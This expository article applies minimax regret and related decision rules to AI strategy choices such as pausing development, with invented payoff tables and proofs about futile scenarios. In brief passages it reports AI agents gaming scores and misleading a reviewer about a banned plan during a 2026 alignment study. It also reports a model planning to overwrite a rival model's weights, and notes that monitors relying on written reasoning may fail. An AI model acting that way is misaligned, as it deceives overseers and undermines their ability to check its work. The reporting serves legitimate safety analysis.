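# Futile scenarios in minimax-regret analysis of AI strategy

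## Payoff tables, regret and scenarios that no option changes

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a course of action when nobody can say with confidence how likely the possible futures are. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it, or similar rules, to questions such as whether to pause AI development. Some of the futures they consider end the same way whatever anyone does. Perhaps sufficiently advanced AI will kill everyone no matter how much safety research people do or how long governments hold the technology back, or perhaps it will turn out well without any special effort. Should such futures influence the choice of strategy? Ignoring them seems reasonable because the choice makes no difference in them, but they can still affect decisions. Someone who thinks catastrophe is probably inevitable may take that as a reason to give up, and maximin, one of the oldest rules for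 deciding without probabilities, can yield no recommendation once a single hopeless future is included.

### Options, scenarios and payoffs

An option is a strategy the decision maker could choose. A scenario, which decision theorists usually call a "state of nature", is one way the world might be, outside the decision maker's control. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result of an option is in a given scenario. A payoff table lists these numbers, with options as rows and scenarios as columns.

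In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard J. Savage (1972) imagines a person about to climb a ladder who wonders whether it is defective. A new ladder costs one unit. If the old ladder is defective, using it causes an injury equivalent to losing ten units, and if it is sound, the person gets the job done, which is worth one unit.

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
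|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 |

The columns hold facts about the ladder. "The person falls" could not be a column, because falling depends partly on what the person does. Similarly, in AI strategy, "everyone dies" is an outcome, while "given the facts about AI, every strategy ends in extinction" is a scenario.

Each number in a payoff table may already be an average. In Savage's general treatment, it is the option's expected payoff given the scenario. On a scale from 0 for the worst future to 100 for the best, a payoff of 20 could mean a poor future for certain, or a one-in-five chance of the best future and a four-in-five chance of the worst.

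If the person knows how often such ladders fail, the usual advice is to maximise expected value. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s, and p(s) for the probability of that scenario. The rule is then:

Choose the option a with the largest sum, over all scenarios s, of p(s) × u(a, s).

Under the expected-value rule, the best option is the one with the highest average payoff, with each scenario weighted by its probability. In the ladder example, that option is using the old ladder as long as the chance of a defect is below 2 in 11, or about 18%.

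### Why some analysts want rules without probabilities

There are records of past ladder accidents but none of AI catastrophes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may be one. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921, and is also called "deep uncertainty" or "ambiguity". Sunstein says it can arise when an event is new or cannot repeat.

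It is always possible to state a probability. In an example Sunstein borrows from Jon Elster, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on it. Sunstein also rejects the old practice of treating all outcomes as equally likely. He calls the assumption arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one outcome over another is not a reason to think them equally likely. Some people dispute that probabilities are ever completely unavailable. Savage himself came to hold that a person always has some degree of belief to work with, and people who forecast AI risk do state probabilities. The disagreement is over how far to rely on them.

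A decision maker can rule out some options without assigning probabilities to scenarios. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should discard any "weakly dominated" option, meaning one that some other option matches or beats in every scenario and beats in at least one. After that step, they write, there is no single best way to proceed, only reasonable ones. Some people go no further than dominance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *From cluelessness to clarity with a different question*, discusses a rule that it attributes to Anthony DiGiovanni, on which one option beats another only if it comes out ahead in every scenario. Pausing AI looks better in some scenarios and worse in others, so the rule gives no ranking.

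Other analysts look for an option that does tolerably well in every scenario on the list. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, recommends that AI planners borrow Robust Decision Making, a method that generates thousands of scenarios and looks for policies that hold up in nearly all of them. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 model structures from the published literature and averages over the uncertain parameters within each. It then ranks policies by minimax regret across the structures, because experts have no agreed probabilities for them. Minimax regret needs no probabilities for the columns of a payoff table, but the payoffs within each column can still be averages based on probabilities.

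### Wald's rule and Savage's repair

The rule that Savage set out to improve came from Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces its history. In 1939 Wald suggested that a statistician who has no prior probabilities to use should pick the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. By 1945 he was treating the problem as a game against Nature, and in his 1950 book he gave a reason for doing so: nobody supposes that Nature wants to hurt the statistician, but since Nature's choice is unknown, it is perhaps not unreasonable to act as if it did. Wald counted in losses, which one wants small. In payoffs, which one wants large, the same rule is maximin:

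Choose the option a with the largest value of [min over s of u(a, s)].

In words: find the worst payoff each option could bring, and take the option whose worst payoff is best.

TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend the rule to people in charge of health, security or safety. Sunstein thinks regulators of AI may find it tempting, but he warns that removing the worst case can itself cost a great deal or sacrifice large benefits.

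For the ladder, maximin favours buying a new one, because −1 is better than −10. That may be sensible, but Savage objected to what happens when the person can test the ladder first. He gives no numbers for this, but suppose a free test misses one defective ladder in a hundred and wrongly condemns one sound ladder in a hundred. A person who follows the test can expect −1.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.98 if it is sound. The worse of these is slightly below −1, so maximin still favours throwing the ladder away, and it would do so for any test that could miss a defect. Savage found it absurd that evidence should make no difference, and thought this made the rule untenable for statistics.

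The trouble lies in the one unit that a defective ladder costs even a person who does everything right. Savage's remedy was to measure each option against the best that anyone could have done in that scenario. He proposed it in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. The regret of an option is

r(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s),

where b runs through all the available options, including a itself. In words, regret is the payoff of the best available option in a scenario minus the payoff of the option chosen. It is never negative. Minimax regret is then the rule:

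Choose the option a with the smallest value of [max over s of r(a, s)].

The minimax-regret rule finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. Always buying a new ladder risks a regret of 2, if the old ladder was sound, while following the test risks a regret of only 0.09. The test now guides the decision because regret excludes costs that nobody could have avoided. Futile scenarios will drop out for the same reason.

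Savage preferred the word "loss" because he thought "regret" was emotionally charged and likely to suggest that the decision maker later learns what went wrong. Regret is the difference between the best payoff available in a scenario and the payoff received, so it can be zero even in a scenario as appalling as extinction. Savage claimed little originality for the idea. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best available payoff is zero in every scenario, and minimax regret coincides with Wald's minimax rule. The two rules can differ when some scenarios allow much better results than others, as AI scenarios surely do.

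Minimax regret subtracts payoffs, so the sizes of the gaps between them must be meaningful, whereas maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. This is a drawback in AI strategy because it is hard to put a number on how much worse extinction is than a mediocre survival.

Some people, including Savage, found the repair unsatisfactory. In his book he imagines an even-money bet that American cars will have given up internal combustion engines by 1970. Under a strict application of minimax regret, the person should toss a coin over whether to take the bet, though any sensible person would bet against it. Savage defended the rule modestly, saying it can be acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the alternatives risk. He also thought it could be useful in groups whose members share values but hold different beliefs about the facts, because it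 limits how bad the group's decision can be in any one member's judgement. AI policy is in a similar situation, although many people there also disagree about values. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, argues that regret does not escape the fault Savage found in Wald's minimax rule. He shows that for every payoff table with at least three scenarios, in regret form or not, there is some experiment on which the minimax rule is "ultrapessimistic" in Savage's sense. So although regret restores the value of evidence in the ladder case, it does not always do so.

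### An invented table for AI strategy

The table below applies these ideas to AI. Its numbers are invented and serve only to show how the rules work. The scale runs from 0 for human extinction to 100 for the best future.

| | Doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Safety push | 0 | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Pause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 70 |

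Proceed means continuing to develop AI at the present pace with the present precautions. A Safety push continues development but adds a very large programme of safety research. A Pause halts work on the most capable systems for some years.

In the Doomed scenario, extinction follows on every option, perhaps because no method that people could find would make a very capable system pursue the aims its makers intend. A pause only postpones extinction. In Safe by default, ordinary engineering produces well-behaved systems and extra precautions add nothing. In Technique decides, a workable safety method exists, but people will find it only if they look hard. The Safety push does best, and a Pause helps somewhat by giving researchers more years. In Time decides, the Pause does best because understanding needs time to mature and institutions need time to adapt, and money cannot speed this up much.

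Proceed never does better than the other two options and does worse in two columns, so it is weakly dominated. It stays on the list because the payoffs leave out the drawbacks of a Safety push or a Pause, which are the main case for Proceed. Wald and Savage would also have allowed lotteries among the options, such as a coin toss between the Safety push and the Pause. The table omits them because a government seems unlikely to settle AI policy that way. Under maximin, all three options tie because each has a worst payoff of 0, despite gaps as wide as 60 points elsewhere in the table.

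A futile scenario is one in which every option has the same payoff. It is doomed if every option ends in catastrophe and safe by default if every option ends well. Doomed and Safe by default are both futile, although one is the worst column in the table and the other the best. In a pivotal scenario, the choice of option makes a large difference. Technique decides and Time decides are both pivotal, because in each the best option scores 60 points more than the worst.

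In a nearly futile scenario, the options' payoffs differ only slightly. The table has none, but changing the Doomed column from 0, 0, 0 to 0, 3, 1 would create one, in which safety research has a very slim chance of averting extinction and a pause has a slimmer one. No sharp line divides nearly futile scenarios from pivotal ones. A gap of 3 is small if the other columns have gaps of 60, but not if they have gaps of 5.

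All these labels depend on which options and scenarios someone has chosen to list. Dominitz and Manski stress that a different list of scenarios can lead to a very different choice, even if the options, payoffs and rule stay the same. A dispute over pausing AI is an example. The LessWrong post *Why I think pause is impossible* applies minimax regret on the ground that nobody can pin down the relevant probabilities. Its author reasons that a country that pauses can never rule out a rival's secret race to a decisive lead, and that the regret of having paused would then be enormous, so racing minimises maximum regret. A commenter objected that the analysis leaves out the reason for pausing, which is that the AI systems themselves might win and every country lose, a danger that may shrink as people learn how to manage it. In effect, the commenter wanted a column like Time decides. The author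 answered that the extra years would only prolong the argument about whether the pause was working, without bringing agreement on whether the danger was shrinking.

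## How to check that a scenario is the same for every option

In the invented table, the Doomed and Safe by default columns are futile because each was written with the same number for every option. In a real dispute, someone has to show that the numbers are equal. People who claim that nothing anyone does about AI will matter are usually thinking of one feature of the future, most often whether humanity survives. Options that lead to the same result on that feature can still differ on others.

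To test such a claim, first write it as a scenario, such as "no training method can give a highly capable system the goals its makers intend". Then hold that scenario fixed and answer four questions for each option.

1. Survival: does humanity come through, and if it does not, what happens to it?
2. Timing: when does that outcome arrive?
3. The years before: what do people spend, give up or enjoy until then?
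4. Quality: if humanity survives, how good is the future that follows?

The scenario is futile only if every option gets the same four answers. In principle, a gain on one question could exactly cancel a loss on another and leave the payoffs equal, but they would no longer be equal if someone valued money or years of life slightly differently.

The questions correspond to parts of a payoff. For option a in scenario s, write

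u(a, s) = B(a, s) + P(a, s) × K(a, s).

B is the value of the years before the outcome, minus what people spend in them, and it grows if the outcome comes later. P is the chance that humanity survives. K is the average value of the future if it does, though an average can hide differences between cases. A future after catastrophe counts as zero. If P is 0 for every option, K drops out, and the options can differ only in timing and the years before the outcome. If P is 1 for every option, K has its largest possible effect.

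Strictly speaking, the Doomed column fails this test, because a Pause delays extinction and gives people extra years of life, while a Safety push uses up money. The three entries are still zero because the table leaves out costs and uses a scale that runs up to the best possible future, on which a few more years of ordinary life round to zero. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today would choose a different scale, and the entries would no longer be equal.

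### The routes by which humanity might survive

A scenario is doomed only if every route to survival is closed whichever option the decision maker takes. Three philosophers have drawn up a list of the routes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from a two-step argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and each step can fail in two ways:

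- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these routes is enough, so a person who shows that alignment research will fail has ruled out one and still has three to deal with. A technical plateau requires very little of anyone, which makes it a natural way for a scenario to be safe by default, whereas a cultural plateau depends almost entirely on what people do. Cappelen and his co-authors think a ban is most likely to come after an accident, and they advise people to prepare to use accidents to win one. In a footnote they add that if every survival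 story fails, people should still try to delay the end, which is a judgement about timing in a scenario where survival is hopeless.

The list may be incomplete. Leonard Dung pointed to futures with many superhuman systems, in which the aligned ones hold the others in check. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that their method can therefore overstate the risk, though they doubt it does so by much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will skip a party, where considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter gives a roughly right answer. That may be so, but a roughly right answer isn't enough to show that catastrophe is certain, because the column would be unequal if only some options opened a route that the list missed.

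Whether a scenario is the same for every option can depend on what counts as survival. Cappelen and his co-authors count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh would add a world in which people live on with very low wellbeing because AI systems have taken most of the resources. If she is right, a column marked "catastrophe" for every option could contain extinction under one and a miserable existence under another, and few people would score those the same. Cappelen and colleagues answer that competition for resources severe enough to push people down to subsistence would probably push them below it.

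Vredenburgh's other difficulty concerns danger that builds up slowly. Drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she separates "decisive" risks, such as nuclear war, from "accumulative" ones, such as a financial crisis, in which an interconnected system loses resilience over years until a shock brings it down. Modestly capable AI, spread through the economy, the military and politics, might weaken societies in this way, so the danger could continue after a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI systems can cause extinction over hundreds of years, they are so powerful that, by their definition, no technical plateau has occurred. This keeps their categories consistent, but it does little to help an observer who sees AI capabilities level off and wants to know whether precautions still matter. Vredenburgh suggests that societies test their resilience as central banks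 stress-test lenders. Such tests would be useless in a scenario that was truly safe by default, but they might be very useful in the one she describes.

### Claims that catastrophe will come regardless

*Core views on AI safety*, a March 2023 essay by the AI developer Anthropic, divides the future according to how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In its pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". The reason it gives is that people may be unable to control, or dictate values to, a system more intellectually capable than they are.

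Taken alone, that sounds like the Doomed column. Yet Anthropic concluded that in such a scenario nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI, and that its own job would be to produce evidence of the danger and persuade the world's institutions to prevent it. For "near-pessimistic" scenarios it proposed safety research combined with a halt to AI progress. In the terms Cappelen and his co-authors use, the pessimistic scenario rules out alignment and oversight but not a cultural plateau. Proceed and a Safety push then lead to the same outcome, which a lasting ban would avoid. The table's Doomed column is bleaker than Anthropic's scenario, because in it people resume development after the Pause and extinction follows anyway.

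Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This complicates any test of futility, because the evidence needed to tell the scenarios apart may arrive after the choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a similar case with far more confidence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what the systems end up wanting. Training rewards useful behaviour, but the drives it produces may lead to different behaviour in new circumstances, much as people crave sugar even when they don't need the calories. A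 superintelligence with strange goals would have both the reason and the ability to take the resources people depend on. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would leave no chance to learn from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the science of alignment is nowhere near mature enough to succeed at the first attempt.

Anyone who accepts all of this should expect a Safety push to end the same way as Proceed. But the argument applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, and the authors want an international halt because they think it would change the outcome. They offer no support for the view that nothing can be done. A reader who takes away only the part about research would wrongly conclude from the failure of one option that every option fails in this scenario.

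### The claim that one developer's pause changes nothing

A scenario can also be called futile on the ground that rivals will carry on. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, changed this commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. The magazine PC Gamer, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, summed up the reasoning as "basically pointless".

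The passage that PC Gamer quotes from Anthropic's policy contains a different claim from the magazine's own phrase. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause would do harm, the options differ on survival, so the scenario is not futile and the company has an argument against pausing alone. Someone who thinks that a lone pause would shame rivals into following, or would prompt a government to act, also believes that the options differ, but expects the pause to help. The magazine's phrase fits only the view that rivals will reach the same systems at the same time, with the same safeguards, whatever Anthropic does.

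Anthropic already warned in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, as Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Whether rivals' actions belong in the columns (scenarios) or the rows (options) depends on who is deciding. One company can't control what its rivals do, so for the company those actions belong in the columns. For a group of governments able to reach an agreement, some of those actions move to the rows. A ban by Europe alone is an intermediate case. Cappelen and colleagues say it would plausibly have little effect on the total harm, since the United States and China would continue, and a scenario in which they continue would then be nearly futile.

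Whether a futility claim is true can also depend on the period it covers. Vredenburgh observes that each decision to develop or release a slightly more capable system adds very little risk, while the whole series adds a lot. A precautionary rule may therefore permit a single release but forbid the series. Similarly, "Holding back this model would change nothing" may be nearly true of every model but badly wrong about a policy covering all of them. Cappelen and colleagues add that even one year of development has indirect effects, since it embeds AI more deeply in society and makes a later ban harder. A person checking a futility claim should therefore ask the four questions about the options as they appear in the table. The table's Pause lasts some years and covers all the most capable systems, so evidence about one company skipping one release is of little use in judging it.

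### Alignment by default, and why survival is not enough

At the other extreme, some people expect AI systems to turn out well without special effort. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described one way this could happen in the LessWrong post *Alignment By Default* (2020). A system trained to predict large amounts of data about the world would probably form some concept of human values, because people's values help to explain what they do. Later training on human feedback might then attach the system's goals to that concept. Wentworth gave this only about a one-in-ten chance. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were much more confident in *AI is easy to control* (2023), partly because developers can inspect and alter every part of a neural network, which nobody can do to a human brain.

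Rory Svarc, another of the critics whom Cappelen and colleagues answer, defends alignment on the more modest ground that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since states with conflicting goals often don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that humanity could hardly deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also cite experiments in which current models behaved badly, including one in which a model planned to replace a competing model's weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) with its own. Such results are evidence against the idea that ordinary training is enough to produce good behaviour. They are weaker evidence against the assumption in the table's Safe by default column that ordinary engineering will fix bad behaviour as it appears.

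If the optimists are right and every option has a survival chance of 1, the options still differ in spending and in timing, because a Pause delays the medicines and wealth that well-behaved AI would bring. Describing its optimistic scenarios in 2023, Anthropic said that the stakes of its own actions would be "much lower", but it still listed misuse, mass automation and shifts in international power as dangers. Those dangers affect how good the future is if humanity survives, and the claim of futility is weakest on that point.

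Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine that quality in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Their target is a principle of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's called Maxipok, according to which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. To compare an action x with a baseline b, such as doing nothing, they split the difference in expected value into two parts:

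(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people do avoid it. An action's existential impact is the change it makes to P, multiplied by the value of K without the action. Its trajectory impact is the change it makes to K, multiplied by the value of P with the action. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would entrench authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If K is 100 without the government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government is 4 points worse overall, although Maxipok recommends it.

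In a scenario that is safe by default, P_x equals P_b and the existential part is zero. Anyone who then enters equal payoffs has assumed that the trajectory part is zero too. That assumption would follow from something close to the view MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which is that futures cluster in two groups, one nearly worthless and one very good, and that no action can move a future outside them.

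MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that any decent civilisation may eventually converge on the best way to live. But an immortal dictator, to take their example, might learn what is morally valuable and not care. The second is that value may have a ceiling that most surviving societies would come close to. They find this intuitive, but point out that badness seems to have no matching limit, so surviving futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. The third is that one use of resources may be so much better than the rest that any future that doesn't pursue it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Even then, different groups could control different shares of the resources, and the value of the whole would vary with the shares.

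Differences between outcomes short of catastrophe may also last, so the column can't be treated as equal on the grounds that they fade in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi think it at least as likely as extinction that some values, institutions or distributions of power will become effectively permanent this century. For example, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself to check that its goals have not changed.

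MacAskill and Assadi list ways to improve the long-term future without preventing a catastrophe. One is to change when human-level AI arrives, possibly through international agreements, so that people have more time to deliberate. This is very close to the table's Pause. If it works as they hope, Pause should score higher than Proceed in the Safe by default column. It could also score lower, since an authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might resemble the world government they discuss. The three entries of 100 are right only for someone who accepts Dichotomy or expects these effects to cancel out. MacAskill and Assadi admit that the arguments for Dichotomy are interesting and that the matter is not obvious, which is a reason to treat the column as a simplification and check how much depends on it.

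### Evidence from 2026 on whether effort changes outcomes

Philosophical argument can show which comparisons a claimant has skipped, but whether safety research changes how AI systems behave is partly an empirical question. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, published a large experiment on it, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to improve the behaviour of other AI models, and chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can measure.

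| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately "knows" to be false |
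| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of serving the user |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score. The agents could see and build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method that significantly reduced the trained model's general ability did not count.

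The score on each test was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed, or (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 had closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean so that a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

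Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The people had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures for which the people submitted ideas. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. In a further trial, agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 without most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit, against 72% for the released model.

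This is good evidence that safety work can affect how AI systems behave, but weak evidence for choosing between the table's columns. Success this quick, with so few resources, would be expected if Technique decides, but also if ordinary engineering is enough, in which case a very large programme of safety research would add little. The result would not surprise Yudkowsky and Soares either, since the failures they fear come from systems much more capable than those in the experiment.

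Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are stand-ins for what happens when people use the models, and that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a test yet, and others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. A monitoring system also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal their intentions, but it warns that this may not hold for future models.

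*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could go wrong even if the agents never sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results people find hard to judge. Work on these tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it was not. A Safety push that relied on such work could have the same outcome as Proceed, or a worse one if false confidence led developers to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

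## Working out regret, and why a futile scenario adds none

Suppose both futile columns of the invented table pass these checks. The best payoffs are then 0 in Doomed, 100 in Safe by default, 80 in Technique decides and 70 in Time decides. Subtracting each entry from the best in its column gives the regrets below. For example, Proceed scores 20 in Technique decides, where the best is 80, so its regret there is 60.

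| | Doomed | Safe by default | Technique decides | Time decides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Pause wins because its largest regret is 30 points, if technique is what matters, while a Safety push has a regret of 40 points if time is what matters. The margin is narrow and the numbers are invented. The Safety push would win if it scored more than 40 in the Time decides scenario, instead of 30.

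The two futile columns contain only zeros. TU Delft recommends Savage's rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The zeros fit that use because, in the Doomed scenario, a critic could not name an option that would have done better than whatever the politician chose.

### A proof for any futile scenario

Let d be a scenario in which every option has the same payoff c. For any option a,

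r(a, d) = [max over b of u(b, d)] − u(a, d) = c − c = 0.

Regret is never negative, so the largest regret of option a over the other scenarios is already at least 0, and adding a 0 for d cannot raise it. Every option therefore has the same largest regret with or without d in the table, and the ranking of the options stays the same.

Because c cancels, the proof holds whether the futile scenario ends in extinction or a splendid future. It also holds for any number of futile scenarios, as long as the table has at least one scenario that isn't futile. If every scenario is futile, all the options tie at zero regret, which is reasonable because the choice makes no difference. Conversely, if every option has zero regret in a scenario, they all match the best payoff there, so the scenario is futile.

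Someone who includes the Doomed column in the table and someone who leaves it out as far-fetched will therefore choose the same option by minimax regret, provided they agree about the other columns.

### Milnor's axiom about columns

The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, studied rules for deciding without probabilities by setting out simple conditions, or axioms, that such a rule might satisfy. He called one of them Column Linearity:

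Adding the same number to every entry in a column must not change the ranking of the options.

TU Delft's slides call this "bonus invariance". A bonus or penalty that a scenario brings regardless of what the person does should not affect their choice.

Minimax regret satisfies the axiom. If every payoff in a column rises by k, the column's best payoff also rises by k, so k cancels when regret is calculated. In the running table, adding 100 to every payoff in the Doomed column makes it identical to the Safe by default column. Any rule that satisfies the axiom therefore ranks the options the same way whether a futile column holds extinction or the best possible future. The axiom implies only that the payoff level in a futile column does not affect the ranking. For minimax regret, the proof above shows that deleting the column does not affect it either.

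The axiom also helps show how Savage's rule relates to Wald's. If we lower each column of the payoff table until its best entry is 0, each entry becomes the negative of its regret, so applying maximin to the new table is the same as applying minimax regret to the original. The worst entries in the rows are now −60 for Proceed, −40 for the Safety push and −30 for Pause, so maximin picks Pause.

Equal weighting, which decision theorists call the Laplace rule, also satisfies the axiom. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) defines the rule as giving the same probability to every scenario that has no known probability, then picking the option with the highest expected payoff. On the running table, Pause has the highest average at 55, followed by the Safety push at 52.5 and Proceed at 32.5. Pause stays highest if 100 is added to the Doomed column,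 which raises each average by 25, and if the two futile columns are removed, which changes the averages to 60, 55 and 15.

But with equal weighting, the result can depend on how the analyst divides the scenarios that are not futile. Suppose an analyst splits Technique decides into two scenarios with identical payoffs, according to which of two safety methods is the workable one. The averages over the resulting five columns are 30, 58 and 54, so the Safety push wins, although nothing about the world has changed. Splitting Doomed into five kinds of doom would not reorder the options, because each new column adds the same amount to every total. Minimax regret gives Pause after either split, because a copied column has the same regrets as the original.

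Gustafsson defends equal weighting against this complaint. He proves that no rule can satisfy five conditions he finds plausible, one of which is that splitting a scenario into duplicates must not change the ranking. He concludes that every plausible rule has the same problem, so the problem is no special reason to reject equal weighting.

### Rules that a futile scenario can disturb

Maximin violates Milnor's axiom, and so does a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. As M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains, Hurwicz scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

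score(a) = w × [max over s of u(a, s)] + (1 − w) × [min over s of u(a, s)],

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the decision maker sets in advance. If w is 0, the rule is maximin. The table below sets w at one half and shows which option each rule picks as futile columns enter the payoff table.

| Columns in the table | Minimax regret | Equal weighting | Maximin | Hurwicz (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
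| Technique decides and Time decides | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| The same two and Safe by default | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| The same two and Doomed | Pause | Pause | Three-way tie | Safety push |
| All four | Pause | Pause | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

Without the Doomed column, the three options' worst payoffs are 10, 30 and 50, and maximin picks Pause. With the Doomed column, all three tie at 0. The Safe by default column never affects maximin here, because 100 is no option's worst payoff, but it matters under Hurwicz's rule because 100 becomes every option's best payoff. If both futile columns are present, each option has a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 100, so all three score 100w whatever weight w the decision maker chose.

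One might expect a less crude rule to avoid this tie. Hurwicz found that it is hard to avoid. M-Phi gives a simplified version of his theorem, which rests on four conditions:

- The ranking of options is transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every scenario ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every scenario ranks higher.
- It makes no difference which scenarios carry which payoffs.
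- If two scenarios have the same payoffs as each other under both of the options in question, merging them changes nothing.

Any rule that meets these conditions must rank two options equally if they have the same best payoff and the same worst payoff. The proof for the running table uses two imaginary options. One scores 100 in one scenario and 0 in the other three, and the other scores 0 in one scenario and 100 in the other three. Merging the three equal scenarios leaves each option with one good scenario and one bad one. Which scenario is the good one doesn't affect the ranking, so the two options rank equally. Proceed, the Safety push and Pause all lie between these two options, so they also rank equally.

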